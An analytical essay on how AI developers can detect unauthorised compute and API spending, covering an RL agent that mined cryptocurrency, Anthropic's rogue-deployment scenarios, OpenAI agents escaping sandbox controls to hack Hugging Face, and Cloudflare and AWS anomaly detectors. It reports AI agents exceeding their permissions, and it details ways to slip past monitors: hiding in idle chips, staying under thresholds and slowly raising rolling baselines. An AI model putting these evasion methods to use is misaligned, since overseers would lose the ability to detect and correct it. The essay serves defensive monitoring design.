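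*PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured normal variation at Meta, including in a training run on more than 64,000 chips. The median step in that run took 19.3 seconds, and the middle 90% of steps took between 17.6 and 21.6 seconds. If mining consumed 5% of every chip's time, the median would rise to about 20.3 seconds, which is well within the normal range, so nobody could detect the mining from the length of a single step.

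Averaging over many steps makes the loss much easier to detect. If step times roughly follow a bell curve, Meta's figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds, so a threshold of three standard deviations on a single step would catch the 5% loss only about 2% of the time. Averaging 36 steps, which take about twelve minutes, reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 seconds if the steps vary independently. A three-standard-deviation threshold on that average would catch the loss about 98% of the time.

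That result is too optimistic, because the causes of slow steps often persist. Golden and colleagues found that chips slowed down as they reached temperature limits, and they listed network congestion as another source of delay. A hot afternoon could affect hundreds of steps in a row. If such conditions made the daily average vary with a standard deviation of 2%, a threshold of three standard deviations would be 6%, and a 5% loss would push the average past it on only about 31% of days. Adding more steps from the same day would not reduce this variation.

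Changes to the run can also move the expected figure. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that throughput settled at a new level when the amount of data processed per step changed, and again when the run went from 256 chips to 512. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that scattering a job across badly connected machines can make it two or three times slower. Developers therefore have to recompute the expected figure after each such change, preferably from a short test on machines known to be clean rather than from the first day's output under the new settings, when a miner may already be running.

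Such tests can be precise. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), researchers ran each workload three times on small machines that were answering requests, not training models. The typical standard deviation was 0.4% of the average speed, so a 5% loss would usually be obvious. But in a few cases, one run differed from the other two by 9–19%. Overheating did not seem to be the cause, because the slow runs used less power and were no hotter. So an investigator would probably need to repeat a suspicious test before accusing anyone.

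A miner can slow training by more or less than the share of computing time it takes, because in synchronous training every chip has to finish a step before the next one can begin. Suppose a miner takes 5% of the time of one chip in a group of 1,000. That is 0.005% of the group's capacity, but if this chip was already the slowest, the whole job slows down by about 5%. If the chip normally finished 5% ahead of the slowest, the miner could use that slack without delaying the job. Such slack is common. Golden and colleagues found that speeds for the same calculation varied between chips by 1.6–14%, depending on the hardware and the cluster.

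### Why reinforcement learning is harder to predict

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, a model learns from text that its developers have already collected. Each step normally processes a fixed number of tokens, so the developers know how much work each step involves. *Neurograf v1*, for example, reports roughly constant throughput over most of each pretraining run.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at tasks and then learns from them. One attempt may end after a few commands while another spends a long time compiling software, and chips can sit idle while the last few attempts finish. The model's behavior also changes as it learns, so longer attempts may be a sign of progress. ROME's training software also discarded attempts spoiled by faulty tools and started replacements, so an unreliable outside service could reduce useful output, just as cryptocurrency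 mining could.

A mining program can also run on idle chips without reducing training output. Suppose a chip is reserved for 100 hours and spends 70 of them training, processing a million tokens an hour. If the miner runs for 3.5 of the 30 idle hours, equal to 5% of the training time, the chip still processes 70 million tokens.

| Use of the chip | Busy hours | Tokens per reserved hour | Tokens per busy hour |
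|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 70 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mining replaces 3.5 hours of training | 70 | 665,000 | 950,000 |
| Mining fills 3.5 idle hours | 73.5 | 700,000 | 952,000 |

Tokens per reserved hour fall only when mining replaces training. Tokens per busy hour fall by about 5% whether mining replaces training or uses idle time, so measuring utilisation can help detect both. This check requires the meter to count waiting time as idle, but some software keeps a chip active while it waits for other chips.

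Developers could remove some of the uncertainty by testing the learning stage separately. *FlashNext-RL* measured that stage's speed by replaying recorded steps, without generating new attempts. This gives a stable baseline for the learning stage, but it would not have caught ROME's mining, because the agent does not act during a replay.

Comparing sandboxes with one another would have been a more direct way to look for mining. ROCK, the program that managed ROME's sandboxes, can report each running sandbox's resource use. If those figures include accelerators, researchers could compare each attempt with others at the same task. A miner that reduces the whole cluster's output by a fraction of a percent might make its own sandbox use many times more chip time than the others. But reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour accompanies rewards more common, and if most attempts came to include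 some mining, the typical attempt would no longer be a clean baseline. Researchers would then need figures from before the mining began, though an earlier version of the agent may have needed a different amount of computing time for the same task.

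## What AI developers say about noticing unauthorised compute use

Alibaba learned of ROME's mining from a firewall. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives another reason to expect that unauthorised compute use would be noticed: many of its staff have cause to pay attention to chips. It makes this argument in its risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe and what would prevent one.

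### Anthropic's "broad-based compute-use monitoring"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes eight ways in which Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might do serious damage through sabotage. In one of them, a "persistent rogue internal deployment", the model launches a copy of itself with reduced safeguards and runs it unmonitored on Anthropic's systems for a sustained period. The copy could have its own accelerators or be a client program with specially privileged API access. Anthropic treats a rogue deployment lasting less than a few days as a different threat, the targeted sabotage of safety research.

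A copy of a model running on its own accelerators uses chip time that telemetry can record. A client program sends requests to models already running for legitimate reasons, so the number of chips in use may not change, and token metering is a better way to detect it.

Anthropic lists factors that reduce the risk and rates each one strong, moderate or weak. It rates "broad-based compute-use monitoring" weak. In the one-sentence entry, Anthropic writes that chips that can run a model are extremely valuable, that many people at the company do work that could lead them to notice and investigate unwanted accelerator use, and that a moderate number might notice privileged API traffic if there were a lot of it.

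Despite its name, the entry is a claim about people's attention. It gives no expected figure or threshold and makes nobody responsible for investigating. An engineer who thinks a job looks odd is comparing it with some expectation, but nobody else can check how precise that expectation is. Anthropic may well have a more formal system that it has not described, since it removed some passages from the report before publication. Anthropic also assigned the rating itself, and METR (2026), reviewing the February report, described the strengths of these factors as Anthropic's estimates.

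The argument has some force when chips are scarce, because a researcher whose job has waited in the queue all day has a good reason to ask who is using them. It is weakest for chips that nobody is waiting for. In the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators, 120,000 accelerator-hours go unused in a normal week, which is equivalent to about 714 accelerators sitting idle all week. A program that used eight of those would not delay anyone's job.

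The chance of detection also depends on whether employees would notice things independently. Suppose 50 people each have a 1% chance per week of spotting a rogue deployment and following it up. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one person does so is about 40% within a week and about 87% within four weeks. But if all 50 rely on the same dashboard and it leaves out the relevant job, the number of people makes no difference. METR's dashboard had such a gap when somebody was spending its credits.

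A developer could measure how quickly its staff notice unauthorised compute use by starting a harmless job that has no owner, telling only a few people, and recording how long it takes for anybody else to ask about it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, repeats the entry word for word and keeps the weak rating. But Anthropic lowered its rating of another protection, the model's apparent lack of any inclination to start a rogue deployment, from moderate in February to weak. It now thought it somewhat plausible that the model would start one just to finish a task, for example to get around a permission or a rate limit. This motive is much more ordinary than a plan to escape control, and it might lead to a small deployment.

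Both documents argue that an agent that runs for a long time has to get past future safeguards as well as current ones. The April update adds that its attempts to do so increase the chance that security monitoring or compute-use monitoring will catch it. This is reasonable where the safeguards do improve. But a long run can also help the agent, because staff who have seen a job running for three months may assume that somebody approved it, and a rolling baseline can come to count the job's compute use as normal.

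### The August report

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (harmful behaviour that an AI's developers did not intend) as low, up from very low.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on monitoring internal use. Its headings cover automated review after the fact, sandboxing, code review and classifiers that block actions, but not compute use. The April update mentioned compute use in its text but not in its headings, so the August headings don't show whether Anthropic has changed the wording or the weak rating.

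*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that Anthropic now presents its argument as a series of numbered claims. It places persistent rogue deployment under the claim that harm from irreversible threats is likely to be mitigated. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was not convinced by Anthropic's reasons for thinking it would catch such a deployment, but accepted that Anthropic would probably detect one as extensive as its definition requires. This leaves open whether it would detect smaller ones.

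thezvi also pointed to something that Anthropic's staff had missed. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, which it began because of events at OpenAI. Internet access is not the same as chip use, and people may watch an expensive resource more closely. Still, this was a legitimate evaluation doing something that nobody had approved, on a large scale, and it did not attract attention at the time.

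### Eight accelerators among 10,000

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, so small deployments deserve attention.

Suppose an agent in the invented cluster runs a rogue copy of a model on eight accelerators, a common number for a single server. The copy uses 8 × 168 = 1,344 accelerator-hours a week. The standard deviation of the cluster's forecast is 16,800 hours, so the copy adds 0.08 standard deviations to the difference. The difference exceeds the threshold of 50,400 hours about once in 740 weeks when nothing is wrong, and about once in 570 weeks when the rogue copy is running.

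Monitoring for longer does not help much. Over n weeks the extra hours total 1,344n, while the standard deviation of the summed forecast errors grows to 16,800√n if the errors are independent. The extra hours reach three standard deviations only when 0.08√n = 3, which takes 1,406 weeks, or 27 years.

Dividing the cluster into smaller groups doesn't solve the problem either, at least while the check remains a forecast. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the cluster, the standard deviation for a group of g accelerators equals √g accelerators running all week. That is 100 for the whole cluster and about 32 for a group of 1,000. To bring the three-deviation threshold down to eight accelerators, the developer would need groups of about seven (3√g = 8). A group that small is smaller than the deployment the check is supposed to detect, and a weekly forecast for seven chips means very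 little.

The developer can instead use reconciliation, which matches telemetry against a register listing the owner and purpose of every accelerator in use. Eight busy accelerators without an entry would then stand out, regardless of the cluster's size or the forecast's accuracy.

This is a considerable advantage, because a forecast error of 1% of capacity is probably optimistic for research. With an error of 5%, the threshold would rise to 1,500 accelerators, and eight accelerators would add less than 0.02 standard deviations. Anthropic's account gives some reason to expect large errors. By April the company was using Mythos Preview across research, model training and security, with and without frequent human involvement, so demand for chips depended partly on what agents decided to run. The pace of research may be changing too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in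 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. If so, last quarter's chip use is a poor guide to next quarter's. This evidence is indirect, and a developer could provide better evidence by publishing the errors in its past forecasts.

If an agent starts a job under an employee's account, the register lists that employee as the owner, even if they don't know about the job. Each job therefore needs an approved purpose and amount, as API keys do, and the listed owner also has to confirm that the job is theirs. Confirmation is weak evidence if the agent can read and answer the owner's messages.

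Asking researchers to confirm every job would be tedious. If the average job used eight accelerators, a full cluster of 10,000 would run 1,250 jobs at a time, or about six for each of 200 researchers, who would soon approve them without looking. A developer could instead ask only about jobs that have run past their approved time and a random sample of the rest. If it checked a new random 5% of running jobs each week, it would have a 49% chance of picking a given rogue job within 13 weeks and a 93% chance within a year.

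A register of accelerators would miss a rogue client with privileged API access, because the chips that run its requests already have a legitimate owner and purpose. To guard against this, the developer would also need to set an allowance for each privileged key. A similar allowance could have limited the theft at METR.

### How OpenAI discovered the July 2026 incident

An incident at OpenAI gives some idea of which records reveal this kind of behaviour. In July 2026 the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then attacked the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been communicating through an internal package server, which supplies software to other machines.

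*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the incident. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, largely by using its own AI. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was itself affected. On 19 July OpenAI identified the attack on its package server and began investigating and revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation.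 Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same incident.

In this sequence, OpenAI's discovery began with the package server. Neither Willison's entries for those days nor Avcioglu's account mentions a discrepancy in chip use or spending. Compute records do not appear to have prompted the discovery, though they may have helped OpenAI reconstruct what happened.

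A forecast of total compute would probably have shown nothing unusual, because OpenAI had started the evaluations itself. A register would not have flagged the accelerators that ran the agents either, because they had an owner and an approved purpose. Exact matching might have worked better on the machines that the agents broke into. Commands from a cybersecurity test did not belong on OpenAI's research computers, and Hugging Face could in principle have compared the processes on its 41 machines with the jobs it had scheduled.

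Some OpenAI staff noticed a problem about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Agents also caused an outage of the package server in early July. Anthropic's argument requires staff both to notice unwanted use and to investigate it. A threshold that obliges a named person to act would address the failure to act on these signs more directly than having more people watching.

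OpenAI's plan of action includes tighter network access, more confined testing, better alerts, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Accelerator-hours and spending do not appear in its headings, though "enhanced monitoring and alerting" could include them. The summary of METR's assessment does not describe compute checks at Google or Meta either. Companies could remove non-public details from that assessment before publication, so the lack of a public description is weak evidence that they have no such checks.

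### What outside assessors could check

Outsiders can test a developer's claims about its compute records only if they have access to those records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the August report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could not have checked a statement about what staff would notice against a log of jobs. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

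METR had much more information when it reviewed the part of the report on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact that information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low but disagreed about the warning threshold. The review was about the speed of research rather than the misuse of chips, but similar terms would suit a review of compute use.

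A company can also limit what outsiders find through the questions it asks them. OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse its July incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the commands that five agents ran on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July. As thezvi noted, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the risk report but had not done so for the August one.

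Embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, could do the matching themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms to change, because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators. An assessor with that access could choose a week without notice, take the telemetry directly from the machines and ask who owned each job.

The assessor would first have to establish that the telemetry was complete. If purchase and rental invoices list 10,000 accelerators and the telemetry covers 9,992, somebody has to account for the other eight before the assessor can rely on the rest of the check. The invoices should come from the suppliers rather than the company's own files.

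Government standards could make such checks more regular. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. If the standards cover compute, they could require a named owner for every job and a copy of the telemetry that cluster administrators cannot alter. They could also require unannounced test jobs to measure how long staff take to notice unauthorised use of eight accelerators.

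## Spending thresholds that follow each user: Cloudflare's 2026 design

A single spending threshold rarely suits every user, so Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, offers one that adjusts to each user. A company can route its staff's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers through Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which counts the requests and calculates their cost. In August 2026 Cloudflare added a dashboard that compares each user's spending with that user's recent history. According to Cloudflare's *Track AI spend and catch anomalous usage with User Insights* (2026), a sudden jump above a user's usual pattern is often the first sign of a stolen credential or a misbehaving agent.

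### Two conditions and a dollar floor

The system looks at the cost of a session, which is a group of related requests. For each user it takes all the sessions of the last 30 days and finds their 95th percentile, the cost that only 5% of them exceed. Cloudflare states in its documentation that the system flags a session only if both of these conditions hold:

- The session cost more than twice the user's own 95th percentile.
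- It also cost more than the 99th percentile of all sessions in the organisation.

In *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, Lu, Johnson and Kumar explain these choices using Cloudflare's own traffic. Most sessions there cost well under $10, the company-wide 95th percentile was $20, and the 99th was $200. The table applies the rules to four invented sessions at an organisation whose 99th percentile is also $200.

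| Session cost | User's 95th percentile | More than twice the user's figure? | More than $200? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $5 | No | No | No |
| $50 | $5 | Yes | No | No |
| $500 | $300 | No | Yes | No |
| $500 | $50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing each user with their own history prevents false alarms about heavy users, for whom a $500 session may be routine. The organisation-wide figure prevents alarms about sums too small to matter, such as $5 spent by someone whose sessions normally cost a few cents.

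Lu and colleagues describe an agent that has always spent $5 and then runs a $50 session, to show why a single dollar limit would miss real changes. But under the rules they use at Cloudflare, their system would not flag that session either.

Cloudflare also mentions a dollar floor that a spike must exceed to be worth an administrator's time. They don't give the amount, and the documentation lists only the two conditions. The floor may be the organisation-wide figure, since they call that figure a floor elsewhere in the same post.

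Cloudflare has published no detection results. Lu and colleagues plot real sessions against the thresholds, but they don't report how many sessions the system flagged, how many of those were misuse, or what misuse it missed. The system doesn't block anything, so an administrator has to look at the flagged users and ask them what happened.

Because the rules apply to the cost of each session, they miss misuse spread over many sessions. Someone who keeps every session at $190 never exceeds the $200 figure, and 150 such sessions a day would match the rate of the theft at METR. The dashboard also counts users who cost at least twice the median, which could help. But if a few people do most of the spending, as seems likely at an AI developer, that count will include many honest users.

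The comparison also depends on knowing who sent each request. The system treats all requests without an identity as coming from one anonymous user. Staff can identify themselves by signing in through their employer's identity system, which also leaves fewer API keys to steal. Someone who steals a model provider's own key can send requests directly to the provider, and the gateway will have no record of those requests.

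### Amazon's service and its delay

Cloud providers run similar checks on whole bills. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Cost Anomaly Detection, which uses machine learning to forecast a customer's spending. By default, AWS sends an alert only if spending exceeds the forecast by 40% and the anomaly is worth at least $100. These thresholds serve much the same purposes as Cloudflare's two conditions. Customers can change both and can choose to get an alert when either one is met.

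The main difference is speed. The detector runs about three times a day on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so AWS warns that detection can take up to 24 hours. The default daily email alert may add to the wait. The Mexican startup with the stolen Gemini key was losing about $41,000 a day, so it would have lost half of its total during a 24-hour delay. The detector also needs ten days of history before it can find anomalies in spending on a new service.

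In November 2025, AWS removed one cause of delay by having its detector compare the latest 24 hours of costs with equivalent periods from previous days (AWS, 2025). The detector had been comparing an unfinished day's costs with the totals for complete days, so a morning's overspending could go unnoticed until later.

The service does not monitor products that other companies sell through AWS, including Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. This is a large gap for AI organisations. For these charges, AWS recommends a budget alert, which relies on a figure the customer chooses.

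### How gradual growth becomes normal

Cloudflare's threshold for each user is a rolling baseline, so it rises with the spending it is supposed to check. Suppose a user's 95th percentile starts at $50, and someone with access to the account raises the cost of the account's sessions by 50% every 30 days. In the table, the moving threshold is twice the 95th percentile of the previous 30-day window.

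| Window | Cost of the expensive sessions | Moving threshold | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $113 | $150 | $100 |
| 3 | $169 | $225 | $100 |
| 4 | $253 | $338 | $100 |
| 5 | $380 | $506 | $100 |
| 6 | $570 | $759 | $100 |

No session crosses the moving threshold, although after six months the sessions cost more than eleven times as much as at the start. A fixed threshold of $100 would flag them in the second window. The sessions also pass Cloudflare's organisation-wide figure of $200 in the fourth window, but they aren't flagged, because a session must also cost more than twice the user's own figure. If exceeding the organisation-wide figure were enough, the system would flag about 1% of all sessions whether or not anything was wrong.

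A thief who understands the rule can raise the threshold much faster. Raising a 95th percentile takes only slightly more than 5% of sessions, which is eight or nine for a user with 150 sessions in 30 days. Nine sessions at $100 would raise the percentile from $50 to $100 and the threshold to $200. Nine more at $200 would raise the threshold to $400, and another nine at $400 would raise it to $800. At five sessions a day, if Cloudflare updates the figure at least daily, the thief could run a $570 session after about a week instead of six months.

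A thief might not need to increase spending gradually. The documentation doesn't say whether flagged sessions count towards the user's history. If they do, the first nine very expensive sessions would set off alerts but also raise the percentile, so later sessions at the same cost would pass. The alerts would stop after about two days, and an administrator might conclude that the problem had gone away.

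The drawback of the fixed threshold is false alarms, because legitimate spending can grow along exactly the same curve. An engineer who starts giving longer tasks to agents may well spend 50% more each month. Suppose 200 users each run 150 sessions per window and all their spending grows at this rate. By the second window, at least 5% of their 30,000 sessions cost more than $100, which means at least 1,500 false alarms in 30 days, or 50 a day.

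### Detectors that retrain on an attacker's data

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined this weakness in a detector that monitored a large network for floods of traffic meant to knock a victim offline. Every week, the detector used the previous week's traffic to work out which patterns of variation were normal. An attacker who planned to flood a particular route could therefore send extra, uneven traffic along it in advance, so that large swings on that route would look normal by the time of the attack.

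The researchers tested this on data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector normally missed about 4% of attacks. After a week of extra traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. In a slower version they called "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased traffic by 5% a week, and within three weeks the detector was missing half of all attacks. Before retraining, the detector discarded any traffic it had flagged, but this removed only about 5% of the attacker's extra traffic.

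The slower attack ran on simulated traffic that was stable from week to week. The real traffic had changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. Spending at a fast-growing AI developer is probably even less stable. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that such a detector cannot distinguish harmless drift from deliberate poisoning.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly an attacker can move a simpler detector. It averages the data points in its memory and accepts any new point within a distance r of that average. The attacker's best strategy is to keep adding points at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack. If the detector always remembers n points, each added point moves the average by r/n, so after i points it has moved by

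r × i/n.

If the detector starts with n points and never forgets any, each new point has less influence than the last, and the average moves by at most

r × ln(1 + i/n).

Moving the average by 3r takes 3n points if the detector keeps a fixed number of past points, but at least 19n if it keeps them all. But keeping them all also makes the detector adjust very slowly to legitimate changes.

The attacker does much worse when other people supply most of the data. If the attacker contributes a share ν of the points, other people's points keep pulling the average back, so its expected movement never exceeds r × ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05r. In tests with real web requests and 20 kinds of attack, Kloft and Laskov estimated that an attacker would need to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack.

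These limits don't carry over exactly to Cloudflare's percentiles, but the attacker's share of the data matters there too. An AI agent with its own account supplies all of the account's history, so no one else's sessions pull the baseline back. A thief who shares an account with its owner supplies only part of the history, but can move the account's percentile with slightly more than 5% of its sessions. Moving the organisation-wide percentile is harder because it takes more than 1% of everybody's sessions, but a busy agent might run that many.

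*Can't Boil This Frog*, a 2020 study of neural-network detectors in industrial control systems, found that these detectors could be poisoned but seemed more robust than detectors in other fields. They monitor physical equipment, whose readings have to obey physical laws, whereas nothing similar limits what a user can spend on AI.

### Ways to limit the drift

One remedy is to use statistics that a few extreme values cannot move far. Rubinstein and colleagues built a median-based replacement for the network detector. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) reports that 10% extra traffic significantly degraded the original detector but only slightly affected the replacement. If an AI spending threshold were based on a user's median session, a thief would have to make about half of the sessions expensive to raise it, instead of slightly more than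 5%. But such a threshold would cause more false alarms about people who mostly run cheap sessions and occasionally a long, expensive one. It would also not help against an agent that supplies its entire history.

Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring the rate of false alarms. If it rises too high, the detector stops updating and returns to an earlier, safe state. This works for their detector because moving the accepted region towards an attack leaves some ordinary points outside it. It would not work for a spending threshold, because raising the threshold never makes a cheap session look suspicious. False alarms would fall instead, which an administrator might welcome.

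A fixed limit doesn't change with the user's behaviour. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) describes a feature, added two months before the dashboard, that blocks requests once spending reaches a set amount, such as $200 a day for each user. At that limit, a thief with one user's access could take at most $4,200 in three weeks, compared with about $600,000 at METR. The gateway calculates costs from tokens and model prices, so usage covered by free credits should also count towards the limit. But the limits work only for models with known prices, which may exclude unreleased models like some of those METR tests.

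A spending limit also stops legitimate work. A large evaluation might reach $200 in minutes, and if it runs overnight, nobody may be there to raise the limit. Somebody also has to review every limit as needs change, or staff will come to treat exceptions as routine.

A developer could also limit how fast the baseline rises. Suppose the calculation lets each user's 95th percentile rise by at most 10% per window, however much the user spends. In the example, the second window's threshold would then be $110 instead of $150, and the $113 sessions would cross it. A patient thief could still raise the cost of sessions by 10% per window without crossing the threshold, but after twelve windows each session would cost $157, compared with about $6,500 if the cost had grown by half per window.

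This also makes the system slow to adjust to a legitimate change in spending. If a new project permanently raises the cost of an engineer's expensive sessions from $50 to $150, the engineer will exceed the threshold for five windows, which is long enough to cause alert fatigue.

Human approval can make this adjustment faster. The baseline stays where it is until someone other than the user accepts a new level. Google uses a simple form of approval for the monthly caps that customers can set on a service within a project, as Nambi (2026) explains in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. For AI services, the cap takes effect within minutes of being reached, and the block remains until someone lifts it with a single click. Honest work can therefore resume easily, but the person lifting the block can also approve more spending without asking what it is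 for.

To avoid constant requests, a developer could require approval only when a user's 95th percentile reaches double the last approved level. In the example, this would happen in the second, fourth and sixth windows, so the thief would have to get past three reviews in six months. If 1,000 honest users grew at the same rate, they would generate about 500 reviews a month, or roughly 25 every working day. A cumulative check on spending above the approved level could detect slower growth, but it would add still more reviews.

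A chart of the user's past spending won't help the reviewer, because it rises smoothly whether or not the user is honest. An approved project plan would show whether anyone had expected the sessions to cost $570.

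## Payments for equipment never supplied: the false invoices sent to Google and Facebook

Developers are billed for API use in thousands of small charges, but for hardware and rented machines in a few very large invoices. Someone who diverts the payment of one such invoice can take more in a day than the thief at METR took in three weeks. Between 2013 and 2015, Google and Facebook sent more than $120 million to bank accounts controlled by Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian. They thought they were paying Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that supplied both companies with servers.

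### What the court record establishes

Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the manufacturer and opened accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*). Emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's staff then told Google and Facebook employees to send payments to those accounts. An unnamed source cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Man involved in scheme that bilked Facebook and Google* (2019) put the losses at about $23 million from Google in 2013 and $98 million from Facebook in 2015.

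Lithuanian authorities arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017. Two years later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, and in December 2019 a judge in New York sentenced him to five years in prison. The judge also ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. His own role in the scheme is less clear. A prosecutor told the court that Rimasauskas had "created the infrastructure", and that the government did not allege he had personally induced the companies to pay.

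Accounts also differ on what the companies thought they were paying for. Roberts (2017), in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam*, describes forged invoices meant to trick the companies into paying for computer supplies. But the prosecutors say the emails redirected money the companies already owed the real manufacturer "for legitimate goods and services". In the prosecutors' account, the forged invoices went to banks to justify the size of the transfers. So the public record does not show that anyone paid for equipment that never arrived. This difference affects which check would have worked.

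Very little is public about how the companies discovered the fraud. Google told Roberts that it detected the fraud and promptly alerted the authorities. Facebook asked prosecutors in Manhattan for help recovering its money. Neither company explained what it had noticed, or how long after the first payment it noticed. Google says it recovered its money, and Facebook says it recovered most of its own.

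### Why the budget can look normal

Suppose a developer expects to pay a server manufacturer $2 billion this year, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10%, or $200 million. That is plausible for a company whose orders grow quickly and slip from one quarter to the next. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only if actual spending differed from the forecast by more than $600 million. False invoices for $98 million would raise spending by about half a standard deviation, and the chance of an alarm would stay below 1%.

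A budget based on last year's payments would also include the false invoices. If the developer allows for 40% growth, the thief can take $137 million the following year without adding to the difference between actual and budgeted spending.

If the thief diverts payment of a genuine debt, as the prosecutors describe, comparing spending with the budget does not reveal the theft. The developer planned to pay the $98 million it owed and did pay it, so the difference is zero, however precise the forecast, until the developer pays the debt again, to the real supplier.

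### The three-way match

Accounts departments have a standard control against false invoices called the three-way match. *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes the traditional version, in which staff compare the purchase order, the receiving report and the invoice before payment. All three must describe the goods in enough detail for staff to compare the quantities ordered, received and billed, the quality or type of the items, and the unit price.

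If a developer orders 1,000 servers, receives 900 and gets a bill for 1,000, it pays for 900. It pays nothing on an invoice if there was no order or no delivery. This is a reconciliation, so the developer's total spending on servers doesn't affect the result.

The match depends on different people producing the documents. In the procedure GAO sets out, an official in the unit that ordered or received the goods confirms that they arrived and met the specification. A different, designated person authorises the payment and can be personally liable for it. If one employee can place the order, sign for the delivery and approve the invoice, that employee can make all three documents match for servers that don't exist.

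At the time, agencies could also examine a random sample of invoices below $2,500 instead of all of them, and in some circumstances they could pay up to $25,000 before confirming delivery. GAO accepted that sampling raises the risk of undetected overpayments, and required the savings to outweigh the likely losses. Sampling suits small purchases such as office supplies, but a developer with a few dozen multimillion-dollar server invoices a year has no reason to sample them.

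### Checking who gets the money

None of the three documents compared in a three-way match necessarily shows whether the bank account belongs to the supplier. If Google and Facebook had ordered the servers, received them and owed the stated price, the payments to Rimasauskas would have passed even a perfect match.

| Fraud | Budget comparison | Three-way match | Check on the payee's account |
|---|---|---|---|
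| Invoice for servers nobody ordered | Detects it only if it is large relative to forecast error | Detects it | Detects it if the account is new |
| Real supplier bills for more than it delivered | Detects it only if it is large relative to forecast error | Detects it | Misses it |
| Impostor redirects payment of a genuine debt | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Supplier and employee forge a delivery together | Detects it only if it is large relative to forecast error | Misses it | Misses it |

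The third row describes a common fraud. In October 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reported on nine listed companies that had fallen for fraudulent emails. Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues explain in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* that some of the thieves broke into suppliers' email accounts and asked the companies to change the suppliers' bank details. The companies then paid outstanding invoices into the thieves' accounts. Many of the nine learned of the fraud only from outsiders, such as a foreign bank, the police or a supplier complaining about an unpaid invoice. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from compromised business email at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

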